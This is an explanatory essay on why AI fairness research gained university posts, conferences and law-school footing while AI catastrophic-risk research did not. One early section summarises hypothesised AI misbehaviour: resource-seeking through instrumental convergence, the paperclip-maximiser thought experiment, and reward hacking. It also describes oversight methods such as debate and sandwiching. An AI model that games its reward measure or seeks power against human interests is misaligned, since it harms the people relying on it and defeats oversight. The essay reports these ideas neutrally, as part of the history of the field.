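# Why AI fairness and ethics research found university homes that AI catastrophic-risk research did not

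## What are the two fields, and what is a university home?

Fairness and ethics research on artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of the bias, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Catastrophic-risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction, and how to prevent these outcomes. Fairness researchers turned a workshop into an international conference, and information schools, law schools and computing departments gave many of them lasting posts. Catastrophic-risk research is at least as old, but its best-known university institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. Companies and non-profit organisations now do much of the work. The difference between the fields is one of degree, since each has people inside and outside universities.

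### What each field studies

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) treats "AI ethics" as an umbrella term for work on fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, bias, equity and justice, and sorts the scholarship into overlapping computational, philosophical and critical kinds. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this wide mix of methods to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social science of how science and technology are made and used. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and in the models built from it. Accountability researchers ask which person or institution should answer for a harm, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions intelligible to the people affected.

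A typical question is whether commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru studied this in *Gender Shades* (2018) by comparing the software's accuracy across combinations of gender and skin type. When such a system fails, scholars in this field tend to examine the institutions that collected the data, bought the product and decided whom to use it on, not just the code.

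Fairness research is young as an organised field. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the workshop Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which grew into the field's main conference, to December 2014. (Machine learning means building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules.) The Algorithmic Justice League followed in November 2016 and the AI Now Institute a year later.

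Organised work on catastrophic risk began earlier, and further from the mainstream of computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and self-taught researcher, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, in 2000. A 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later a professor at Oxford, included a now famous thought experiment in which a sufficiently capable machine whose only aim is to make paperclips might turn everything within reach into them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives this history of the field. It appeared in Transformer, a publication whose main funder also funds much of the field.

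The central argument is that as AI systems become more capable, they will get better at pursuing distant goals through long chains of action without supervision. Some of those goals may conflict with human interests, because designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system has a reason to acquire them. Philosophers call this last step instrumental convergence. Each step is open to dispute, and the argument concerns systems that did not exist when Bostrom and Yudkowsky first made it.

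*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned such worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems were how to avoid harmful side effects, prevent reward hacking (in which a system scores well on the measure of success without doing the intended job), keep oversight possible as tasks grow, make exploration safe, and keep behaviour reliable in conditions unlike those of training. Much of this belongs to alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

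A typical question here is how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which the system gives an answer, a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks it, and the first defends it over several rounds. A human judge who can't check the answer directly may still be able to tell which side argued better. Researchers can test such methods on existing models through "sandwiching". They pick a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor steer the model with the method, and then ask the expert to mark the result. The experiment can't show whether a method that works there would also work where no expert exists.

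In Roytburg and Miller's summary, catastrophic-risk researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while fairness and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They found that more than four in five co-authorship links in their sample were between researchers in the same community. They favour merging the two communities, so they have no motive to exaggerate the distance between them.

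### Why the labels are in dispute

Many people call catastrophic-risk research "AI safety", and many others object to the name. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state the objection most fully in *What Is AI Safety?*. They start from a definition that most people in the field would accept, which they call the Safety Conception: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Biased software, breaches of privacy and automated misinformation all harm people, so most fairness research is AI safety research under this definition.

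In practice, however, "AI safety" can have a narrower meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect mission statements, introductory texts and research agendas in which it means, wholly or mainly, preventing catastrophe from future systems. They call this the Catastrophic Conception and say it is as old as the phrase itself. They also reject a different narrowing, which would make AI safety a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude proposals for regulation and philosophical work on the goals of intelligent agents.

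They give an explanatory argument and a practical argument for the broad definition. The explanatory argument is that most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models and has no deep connection with catastrophe in particular. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both come from its training text. A definition that included research on the bomb-making instructions but excluded research on the hate speech would divide the study of a single phenomenon. This argument seems right, at least for technical work on existing systems.

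The practical half of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent with one that admits only work on catastrophe. The first does better, but almost by construction, since it chooses projects by the same standard used to judge success. Someone who thinks extinction outweighs every other harm could adopt the same rule and still admit only work on catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognize this and reply that catastrophic-risk work would then deserve its priority on merit, though they suspect that it would not turn out that way.

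The broad definition also leaves out some of what fairness and ethics researchers do. Some of them ask who may legitimately hold power over automated decisions, value transparency for its own sake, or seek justice for people a system has already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of this work outside AI safety because the work doesn't mainly aim to reduce harm.

The narrow sense of "AI safety", which covers only catastrophic-risk research, is more useful for comparing institutional histories, though the broad sense may still be a good guide to research. If AI safety includes fairness research, it has long had a place in universities and there is little to explain. The difference between the two histories is visible only when catastrophic-risk research is treated separately from fairness and ethics research. Some technical work, such as the study of how models reach their outputs,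 serves both fields and does not belong clearly to either.

### What counts as a university home

Scholars who write about disciplines distinguish a subject that people study from a subject that has institutions. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, an article that also appears on the website of ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, makes departments, conferences and labour markets the marks that separate a discipline from a mere field or topic. By that standard neither field here is a full discipline, because most of their members who hold professorships hold them in departments of something else. A university home is a more modest thing, and a field has one when it passes four tests:

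- There are permanent posts, meaning tenured, tenure-track or open-ended jobs that a department pays for out of its own budget.
- Students can train in the subject, above all as doctoral candidates under supervisors who work on it.
- Researchers have a recognised place to publish, one that colleagues outside the field accept as evidence of quality.
- Some unit of the university, such as a school or department, is willing to renew the other three when people leave or money runs out.

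The last test, whether the subject would keep its place after particular people and grants are gone, is the hardest to pass and the easiest to overlook. A researcher on a three-year grant has a university post only for those three years. A tenured professor of philosophy may write about human extinction for decades, but when she retires her department may replace her with a specialist in Kant. Both would add to a count of university papers without showing that the subject has a home there. Even a named centre at a famous university can depend on one founder and a few donors.

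Hiring for permanent posts varies by country and university, but it usually begins with teaching. A department must persuade a dean to commit a salary for what may be thirty years, and one of the strongest arguments is that students need a course nobody is available to teach. The department then advertises in a particular area, and a committee of its professors reads the applications. Since the committee cannot judge every specialism at first hand, it looks for publications in journals or conference proceedings it already respects, and asks for letters from established scholars elsewhere who know the candidate's subject well enough to assess the work. The professors vote, and the dean approves or rejects their choice. In North America, the new colleague normally faces another round of letters and another vote about six years later, for tenure.

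The existing discipline sets the conditions at every stage. In the 2015 LSE blog post *Returning to an era of infradisciplinarity*, a former director of the University of Toronto's Centre for Criminology and Sociolegal Studies observed that the university constantly urged its staff to do interdisciplinary research but gave the great majority of its tenure-track jobs to traditional departments. This is one person's view of one university, though the hiring procedure makes it plausible. Even so, a new subject may get posts from an old department that wants it. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) suggests that disciplines may compete for resources by claiming the newest and best-funded topics as their own.

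### A theory of how new fields succeed

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) set out to explain why some new research programmes become established and others vanish. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a programme of research or thought against resistance from other scholars. Such a movement has a more or less coherent set of ideas, some form of organisation and a limited life, and it ends by either fading away or settling into a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. According to Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025), in *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, Frickel and Gross's cases included T. H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics, which succeeded, and "psychologism" in early twentieth-century German philosophy, which did not.

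The theory has four propositions, each qualified by "other things being equal". They can serve as a checklist for the two AI fields.

1. High-status supporters. A movement is more likely to arise when eminent scholars are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their subject. Eminence matters because dissent is risky, and a senior professor can survive a failed bet that would end a junior career.

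2. Access to jobs, money and prestige. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, lists employment, intellectual prestige and organisational resources such as departments and networks, and records the claim that a movement's members must in the end occupy secure academic posts if it is to succeed.

3. Places to recruit. Movements grow where their members have sustained contact with possible converts, as in laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments. Those with graduate programmes matter most, since doctoral students are still choosing what to work on.

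4. Framing that suits the audience. Members have to present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of the scholars they hope to win over, including those scholars' sense of what kind of thinker they are. A proposal that strikes statisticians as good statistics has an advantage over one that asks them to become something else.

The list does not include whether a movement's ideas are true. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for MIRI's website, Frickel said that many scientists are largely mistaken in believing that the best new ideas drive science forward. He thought good ideas are necessary, but that the ones that win are those whose champions build alliances and organise support. If he is right, fairness research's greater success in universities is poor evidence that its concerns are more important or that the fears behind catastrophic-risk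 research are unfounded.

It is less certain how much the theory can explain. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of conditions that help or hinder a movement, with little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced particular results. Frickel conceded something similar in the interview. He said that most of the work had relied on case studies, and that he wanted explicit comparisons, including some that would show whether certain kinds of academic institution are more receptive to new movements than others.

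Another difficulty is that secure posts are a cause of success in the theory but part of the definition of success in the four tests of a university home. Saying that fairness research found a home because its members got permanent jobs would therefore only restate the outcome. The theory has to explain why departments offered those jobs.

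## How did fairness research get a conference of its own?

At the start of 2014, a computer scientist who studied discrimination by algorithms had to publish in conferences and journals devoted to other subjects. By 2026 the field had its own annual international conference, now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which received 985 submissions that year. The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is the largest professional society in computing. Hiring committees came to respect FAccT as a venue, and how that happened helps explain how fairness researchers got permanent posts.

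### From a workshop to a conference

The conference began as FAT/ML, a one-day workshop held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 during NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference. In the workshop's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas (2014) wrote of growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in decisions on employment, healthcare, education and policing. According to a review they cited, which President Obama had ordered that year, big data could harm people in ways other than invading their privacy. The workshop's subject was therefore already a matter of public policy.

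Few people worked on fairness. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who attended, had left a company in 2011 to study such questions and write a book about them. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, a 2014 post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew, nobody else had been thinking about them at the time.

A workshop paper does little for a scholar's record, because organisers usually review it lightly and often publish no formal proceedings. The later conference let authors submit such papers again as new work. FAT/ML was more useful as a place to recruit, in Frickel and Gross's terms, because it met inside a conference that machine-learning researchers and their doctoral students already attended.

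By early 2018, related workshops covered recommender systems, language processing, and the transparency of data and algorithms. The organisers brought these groups together in a conference named FAT*, held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. They expected over 450 people, according to a press release on the ACM FAccT website. A committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers and six tutorials. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology at Harvard, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor at Virginia. The committee gave one prize to a mathematical paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It gave another, for technical work with an interdisciplinary side, to a study of software that helped child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen hotline calls. *Gender Shades* also appeared in the conference proceedings.

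Those proceedings made the work count for more in a researcher's career. Most subjects give little weight to conference talks compared with journal articles and books, but computing departments treat the proceedings of selective conferences as a main form of publication, often on a par with good journals. A computer scientist with a paper at FAT* could therefore list it as a full publication from the first year. The dblp page *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, part of the standard computing bibliography, lists that year's volume in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, an established series.

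In January 2019 the ACM became the conference's partner and publisher. A professor who had never heard of fairness research would know the ACM, and could take its name as some assurance of quality when reviewing a candidate's file. That month's meeting in Atlanta had eight subject tracks, according to ACM FAccT's 2019 committee list. Seven covered areas such as theory, statistics, audits and systems, and the eighth, led by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Sandra Wachter, covered law, policy and critical analysis. The meeting also had a doctoral consortium, where students could present their work to senior people in the field.

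The organisers also made the conference less dependent on themselves. ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020) require an executive committee of seven to nine people to make sure that a conference takes place every year. Its members now serve a single three-year term, and terms on the larger steering committee overlap so that some members always know how the conference is run. The committees choose each year's hosts about two years ahead. These rules mean that fairness researchers will still have somewhere to publish after the founders move on, although a conference cannot renew a university post.

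### Room for lawyers and social scientists

Publishing in conference proceedings suited computer scientists but could be useless or even harmful for researchers in other fields. Law reviews and many journals refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere, so a law professor who put her best article in computing proceedings might be unable to publish it where her own faculty would count it. She would also have reason to doubt that machine-learning researchers could judge it. In its strategic plan, ACM FAccT (2019) aimed to be a "home" for both computer scientists and people from the other disciplines the subject needed.

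The call for papers for the 2020 meeting in Barcelona (ACM FAT*, 2019) dealt with both problems. It let authors choose between archival and non-archival submission. The proceedings would include the full text of archival papers but only the abstracts of non-archival ones. The organisers said they offered the non-archival option so that authors could later publish the full text in a journal. Both kinds of paper had to meet the same standard, and reviewers did not know which kind they were reading. A legal scholar could present work to computer scientists, get their comments and still send the article to a law review.

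To provide suitable reviewers, the organisers divided the conference into five tracks: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice and experience, and education. Each author chose a track, which largely determined who would review the paper. A paper that did well then went to an additional reviewer from a different track. A sociologist's paper therefore had to satisfy other sociologists before a computer scientist could object that it had no experiments, which makes its acceptance easier to defend in a sociology department. Review within the discipline also brings the author's work to the attention of senior people whom a university might later ask for reference letters, although nobody seems to have traced how often this happened.

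In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020), who had attended all three conferences, welcomed the new tracks and the new sessions in which activists and others could criticise the field itself. Mixing disciplines was harder in practice. Each talk had an eight-minute limit, and some computer scientists spent theirs on slides full of equations.

The conference changed its name from FAT* to FAccT at about the same time. The by-laws date the change to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, though it was made public just after the meeting. ACM FAccT says the change was aimed at greater inclusion and followed a year of consultation. The new name probably helped researchers' careers less than the new rules on reviewing and publication did.

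### The conference in 2025 and 2026

After a virtual year in 2021, the conference met in Seoul, Chicago, Rio de Janeiro and, in June 2025, Athens. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) reports 812 submissions, up from 725 the year before, of which the chairs accepted 218 (26.8%). For the 2026 meeting in Montreal, the chairs accepted 325 of 985 submissions (33%), according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Those 325 papers were about nineteen times the number at the first meeting.

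Much of the rise in the acceptance rate may come from a new option to revise and resubmit, which is common at journals but less common at computing conferences. In 2026 the FAccT chairs accepted 109 papers at the first round and asked for revisions to another 304 within about three weeks. They eventually accepted 216 of those. In announcing the change, ACM FAccT (2025) argued that authors in an interdisciplinary conference especially need a chance to answer their reviewers. The procedure is also closer to the journal review that scholars in law and the humanities know.

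Growth has strained the reviewing process. The number of reviewers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, while the number of papers rose by a fifth. Some of the 2026 reviewers stopped responding partway through. The conference has also dropped its formal tracks, and authors now label their papers with "focus areas", which the chairs use to find suitable reviewers. In 2025 more than half of all submissions carried the label "evaluations and evaluation practices", so it was nearly useless for matching papers to experts. Of the papers accepted in 2026, 115 focused mainly on evaluation and 30 on law and policy.

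Few researchers now choose the non-archival option. Only 11 of the 218 papers accepted in 2025 appeared as abstracts alone. This could be because scholars outside computing have come to value the proceedings, or because fewer of those who need a journal article now submit to the conference, and the published figures fit both explanations.

Some employers outside computing departments do at least value a FAccT paper. The UT Austin School of Information (2026) advertised a "strong showing" by its faculty and students in Montreal, and began its account of individual papers with a first-year doctoral student. Publicity is weak evidence of how a school hires, but schools tend to publicize achievements that they also consider when evaluating people.

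### What the papers were about

The most thorough study of the conference's early output comes from people who took part in it. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 meetings, including 186 full papers, with the rest non-archival abstracts. They wanted to know what the field studied and what its members thought of it, and some of them already suspected that the field's range of topics and politics was too narrow.

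The researchers first read the papers and labelled them by hand, giving some more than one label. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, while transparency and accountability each came up in 26%. They classed 61% as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts. About 10% were legal and 11% philosophical. Most fairness work concerned unequal outcomes between social groups, and little of it concerned fair procedure. Work on accountability mainly offered auditing tools and industry standards, and included little about regulation.

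Next they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. They set the model to find 22 topics and left one out of the charts because it consisted of words such as "may" and "possibly". Four of the others were about fairness, and these, together with machine learning, dominated the collection.

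Finally, they built a citation network of the FAccT papers, their references and the papers that cited them. An algorithm divided the network into clusters, with many citations within each cluster and fewer between clusters. Because the available citation databases were incomplete, they ran the analysis on two. One of the largest clusters combined fairness with machine learning, and other large clusters dealt with bias in image recognition and in language software.

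The three methods used different evidence (a reader's judgement, vocabulary and citations), and all showed that quantitative work on fairness in machine learning dominated the conference. This finding is solid for the published papers, but the collection contains no rejected work, so we can't tell whether reviewers preferred such papers or authors simply submitted more of them. Legal, social-science and ethical work grew over the four years and had become one of the most prominent themes by 2021. The timing suggests that the 2020 tracks may have contributed, though interest in these questions was also rising outside the conference.

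Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5%) replied. On average, respondents gave the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixed reviewers on the quality of peer review. In written answers, some complained of a split between engineers, social scientists and activists, and some distrusted the influence of technology companies. Others worried that a separate conference might cut off researchers concerned with values from the rest of computer science, or that associating with it might be risky for junior scholars.

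The low response rate limits what these answers can show. Even if the 60 respondents had been a random sample, a figure of 50% could have been off by about 12 percentage points either way. But they were volunteers, and people with strong feelings about a conference are probably more likely to fill in a form about it. At least 12 had helped to organise FAccT, and none of the 54 who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The survey can therefore show that some people who knew the conference well had particular complaints, but not how common those complaints were. The worry about junior scholars still deserves attention, because it runs against the idea that a FAccT paper was always good for a career.

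A narrower study, *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), examined which countries the people studied in FAccT papers came from. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, who are a minority of the world's population but a large majority of research subjects. Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, the study analysed the 128 that used data on people whose country could be identified. In 84% of these, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63% all were from the United States. The Western share was 76% at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. However, FAccT's choice of countries followed rankings of wealth, schooling and democracy less closely than CHI's did.

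Much of this comes from reusing the same data. Ninety of the 128 papers relied wholly on existing datasets, and the two most popular, one on income and one on the risk of reoffending, were American. Septiandri and colleagues also report that 94% of all participants were American, but they counted a dataset's participants again for every paper that used it, so that figure reflects the popularity of a few large datasets more than the number of people studied. The figures on participants also don't directly show where the researchers worked. The researchers behind the 128 papers were based in 20 countries, about two-thirds of them Western, and three-quarters of the papers had authors from only one country.

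### Did the conference create the field?

Computer scientists were studying fairness before the field had its own conference. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace a trickle of papers back to at least 2008, which suggests that O'Neil was less alone in 2011 than she thought. They wrote in October 2018 that interest had exploded over the previous two years, which would put the start of the boom more than a year before the first FAT*. They treated the new conference as one sign that fairness had become a major subfield of machine learning.

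Some fairness researchers also had university jobs before the conference existed. When the organisers announced the 2018 meeting, Barocas was already an assistant professor at Cornell, and Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, was one at Haverford College. Five of the seven members of the 2019 executive committee worked at universities. Their departments may have hired some of them for other research, but a fairness researcher could get a permanent post without the conference existing first.

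FAccT probably did more to bring disciplines together than to start fairness research in computing, which already existed. Without the conference, computer scientists could have gone on publishing at machine-learning conferences and lawyers in law reviews, and each group might have read little of the other's work. The tracks and the non-archival option gave both groups a reason to attend. Later applicants also had a selective venue devoted to their subject that a committee could look up, which the founders had lacked. It is impossible to say how much of this wider field would have formed without the conference, because there is no comparison group.

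The closest comparison, though a loose one, is with catastrophic-risk researchers, who also organised or joined workshops at machine-learning conferences, including Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in 2016 and the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022. Neither workshop became an annual conference with its own proceedings and a system for reviewing work by philosophers, lawyers and engineers separately. This was a modest handicap for the engineers, because a good paper on alignment could go to NeurIPS itself and would count in any computing department. It was a bigger handicap for people who studied catastrophic risk through philosophy, forecasting or policy.

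FAccT was unlikely to become a venue for catastrophic-risk research. Under its 2019 strategic plan, the conference welcomed a wide range of problems if they were "realistic over the near-term", but excluded work on "purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems". The plan does not mention catastrophic risk, and its drafters may have had other work in mind. Still, most reviewers in 2019 would probably have regarded a paper about losing control of a future AI system as hypothetical. Laufer and colleagues labeled 17% of the early papers as about "long-term impact", but the most common subject under that label was trust and disinformation. The conference's stated scope has since widened. For the 2026 meeting, ACM FAccT invited research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", which could cover a good deal of technical work on AI safety.

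## Why could law schools and information schools hire for it?

American law schools taught discrimination law long before hiring software became a concern, and that law already included a test for rules that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more than another. Information schools, many of which began by training librarians, had professors who studied the social effects of computer systems. Fairness researchers could therefore present their work to both kinds of school as building on subjects they already taught. Few catastrophic-risk researchers made a similar case to any professional school. It is less clear whether their subject offered no basis for such a case or hardly anyone with the right training looked for one.

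### How disparate impact works

US law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. One is disparate treatment, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. The other is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule excludes more people from one group than from another, and a worker can challenge it without proving that the employer meant any harm. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in 1971, in a case against the Duke Power Company, which required staff in its best-paid departments to have a certain level of education or pass an internal test. The Court ruled the policy unlawful because of its effect on racial minorities, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

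The doctrine is now part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. A claim has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. Under the statute it must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
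3. Even if that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the employer as well.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for the first step. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, uses it in guidelines that date from 1978 and were still in its 2024 regulations. A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

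Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass an automated screen. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The screen would have met the threshold if at least 48 women had passed.

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but it means little because one more successful woman would have closed the gap. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.83, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap in groups that large. The agencies may treat the gap as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

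A screen that fails the four-fifths test can still be legal, but the employer must validate it, for example with data showing that people who score well on it also do well in the job. Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between two equally valid procedures should use the one with the smaller adverse impact.

### Putting machine learning into the doctrine

In August 2014 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst posted a draft of *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which applied this doctrine to data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets that can guide later decisions. Barocas was one of the organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop, and Selbst was a lawyer who had been an electrical engineer. The article examines what would happen to a Title VII claim if the neutral rule were a statistical model. The California Law Review published it in 2016.

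Barocas and Selbst had already explained the technical half to the EEOC at a hearing in July 2015. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) describes four ways a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

An employer that uses a program to screen applicants first has to define a good employee by something a computer can measure, such as sales or length of service, and each definition may favour different groups. The program then learns from past decisions, so if managers used to turn down graduates of women's colleges, it will learn to do the same. The records may also lack the details that would identify good workers from a disadvantaged group. For example, a program that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will overlook capable people who studied at less prestigious ones.

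The fourth problem arises even when the model is accurate. Evolv, a company that made software to predict which employees would quit, found that one of the best predictors was how far a worker lived from work. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can also be a proxy for race. Evolv left it out, though Barocas and Selbst said other companies still used it.

Accurate models cause the most trouble for the law. They will often pass the second step, where a model that predicts badly may fail because the employer cannot show that it is related to the job. Courts and the EEOC accept statistical prediction of job performance as a justification, and data mining is designed to make such predictions. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even though many of the correlations it finds come from earlier discrimination.

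This finding concerns law as much as software, and lawyers could assess it without checking any code. It also bore on an old dispute among legal scholars over whether discrimination law should stop employers from classifying people by race or sex at all (anticlassification) or should undo the lasting disadvantages of certain groups (antisubordination). An engineer who corrects a model for past bias usually has to take race or sex into account, which antisubordination favours but anticlassification may forbid.

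Within three months, the law professor James Grimmelmann had reviewed the draft on Jotwell, a site where legal academics recommend new work. He found that it covered the same ground three times, first as a technical problem, then as a doctrinal one and finally as a question of reform. He wrote that the limits of race-neutral rules would have been "a familiar enough observation", but that algorithms made it new and urgent. A review like this would give a hiring committee a clear account of how a candidate's work advanced an existing debate.

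The article was also easy to teach. A professor with a course on employment discrimination could assign it after the Duke Power case, and the law school didn't have to create a new course or hire a computer scientist. The article has almost 40,000 downloads on SSRN, where legal scholars commonly post drafts, though many of the readers were probably not lawyers.

Computer scientists also borrowed ideas from law. Raghavan and Kim observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many computer scientists and practitioners who try to make models fair cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. The rule is convenient for them because it is a ratio that a programmer can calculate in one line of code. It is harder to compute whether a practice is a business necessity, and a tool that meets the four-fifths threshold may still be unlawful.

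### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Trump administration has since tried to end federal enforcement of the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). According to the order, disparate-impact liability all but forces employers to balance their workforces by race, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The order told every agency to give enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases that relied on the doctrine. It also revoked presidential approval for parts of the Justice Department's regulations on discrimination by recipients of federal money.

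Only Congress can repeal Title VII, but the order changed how the EEOC enforced it. Mondaq reports that an internal memo directed staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by the end of September 2025 and send the workers letters allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the Department of Justice announced a legal opinion that would also make such suits harder to win (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). An employer would only have to show that a practice was reasonable, useful or served a valid business purpose.

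Former leaders of the agency disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the department relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, objected that the administration was pushing agencies to drop current cases and to ask courts to lift orders those agencies had already won.

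By October 2026 the four-fifths rule was at risk. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC asked for White House review of a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, probably including those on how to identify adverse impact. On 28 October its commissioners voted two to one to rescind separate guidance on applicants with criminal records. But Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain law and workers can still sue, as Duane Morris noted in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

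These changes came too late to affect the hiring of the field's first generation. They may affect hiring of the next, but it isn't obvious whether they will increase or reduce it. Law professors write about contested doctrine, and a constitutional fight over disparate impact gives them plenty to write about. But employers who no longer fear an investigation have less reason to measure the effects of their software. The EEOC has also proposed ending the requirement to keep hiring data by race, sex and ethnicity, and without that data outsiders would find it much harder to check a hiring tool.

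### From library schools to information schools

Information schools were used to hiring across disciplines, although they had no statute to work from. Melvil Dewey opened the first American library school at Columbia in 1887, and for most of the next century such schools taught people to select, catalogue and retrieve documents. Computers threatened that purpose. Columbia closed its school in 1992. Others rebuilt themselves around information in general. Syracuse adopted the name School of Information Studies in 1974, and Berkeley, Michigan and Washington made similar changes between the mid-1990s and 2001. The new schools needed people who understood databases, organisations, economics and law. A hiring committee drawn from these fields could judge a candidate who combined two of them, whereas a traditional department might have thought her only half qualified.

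Several lines of research in or near these schools resembled the later work on fairness. Rob Kling led the development of social informatics, the study of how institutions and social settings affect how people use information technology and what results. A social informatics scholar studying a new hospital records system would look at who had to enter the data and who gained power from it, as well as whether the software ran.

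Value-sensitive design began in the 1990s as a method for bringing human values into a technology while engineers are still designing it. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes three phases, which designers repeat as they learn more. Designers of a hiring tool would begin with the conceptual phase, identifying the people affected and asking what fairness means in hiring. In the empirical phase, they would study how applicants and recruiters use the tool. In the technical phase, they would change the software to support the values they had identified.

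The work closest to modern fairness research was "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article by Batya Friedman, the founder of value-sensitive design, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. Both conditions had to hold. A program that makes random mistakes is unreliable, and one that always rounds prices down is systematically wrong, but neither is biased in this sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias:

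- Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system. A program that copies prejudiced managers has this kind.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design choices. If a screen has room for only ten flights, the airlines that sort first alphabetically may get more bookings.
- Emergent bias appears when people use a system in conditions that its designers didn't expect, as when an office gives a form written for fluent English readers to recent immigrants.

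Almost twenty years later, Barocas and Selbst's account of tainted examples described preexisting bias in a system that learns. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes algorithmic bias as a fully fledged academic subject by the late 1990s, well before the first FAT/ML workshop. So by the time the conference began, some professors had been teaching and supervising related work for a good part of their careers.

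However, information schools got part of their tradition by hiring the people who had started it elsewhere. In 1996 Friedman worked at Colby, a small liberal-arts college, and Nissenbaum at Princeton. Kling had spent most of his career in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, before moving that year to Indiana University's school of library and information science.

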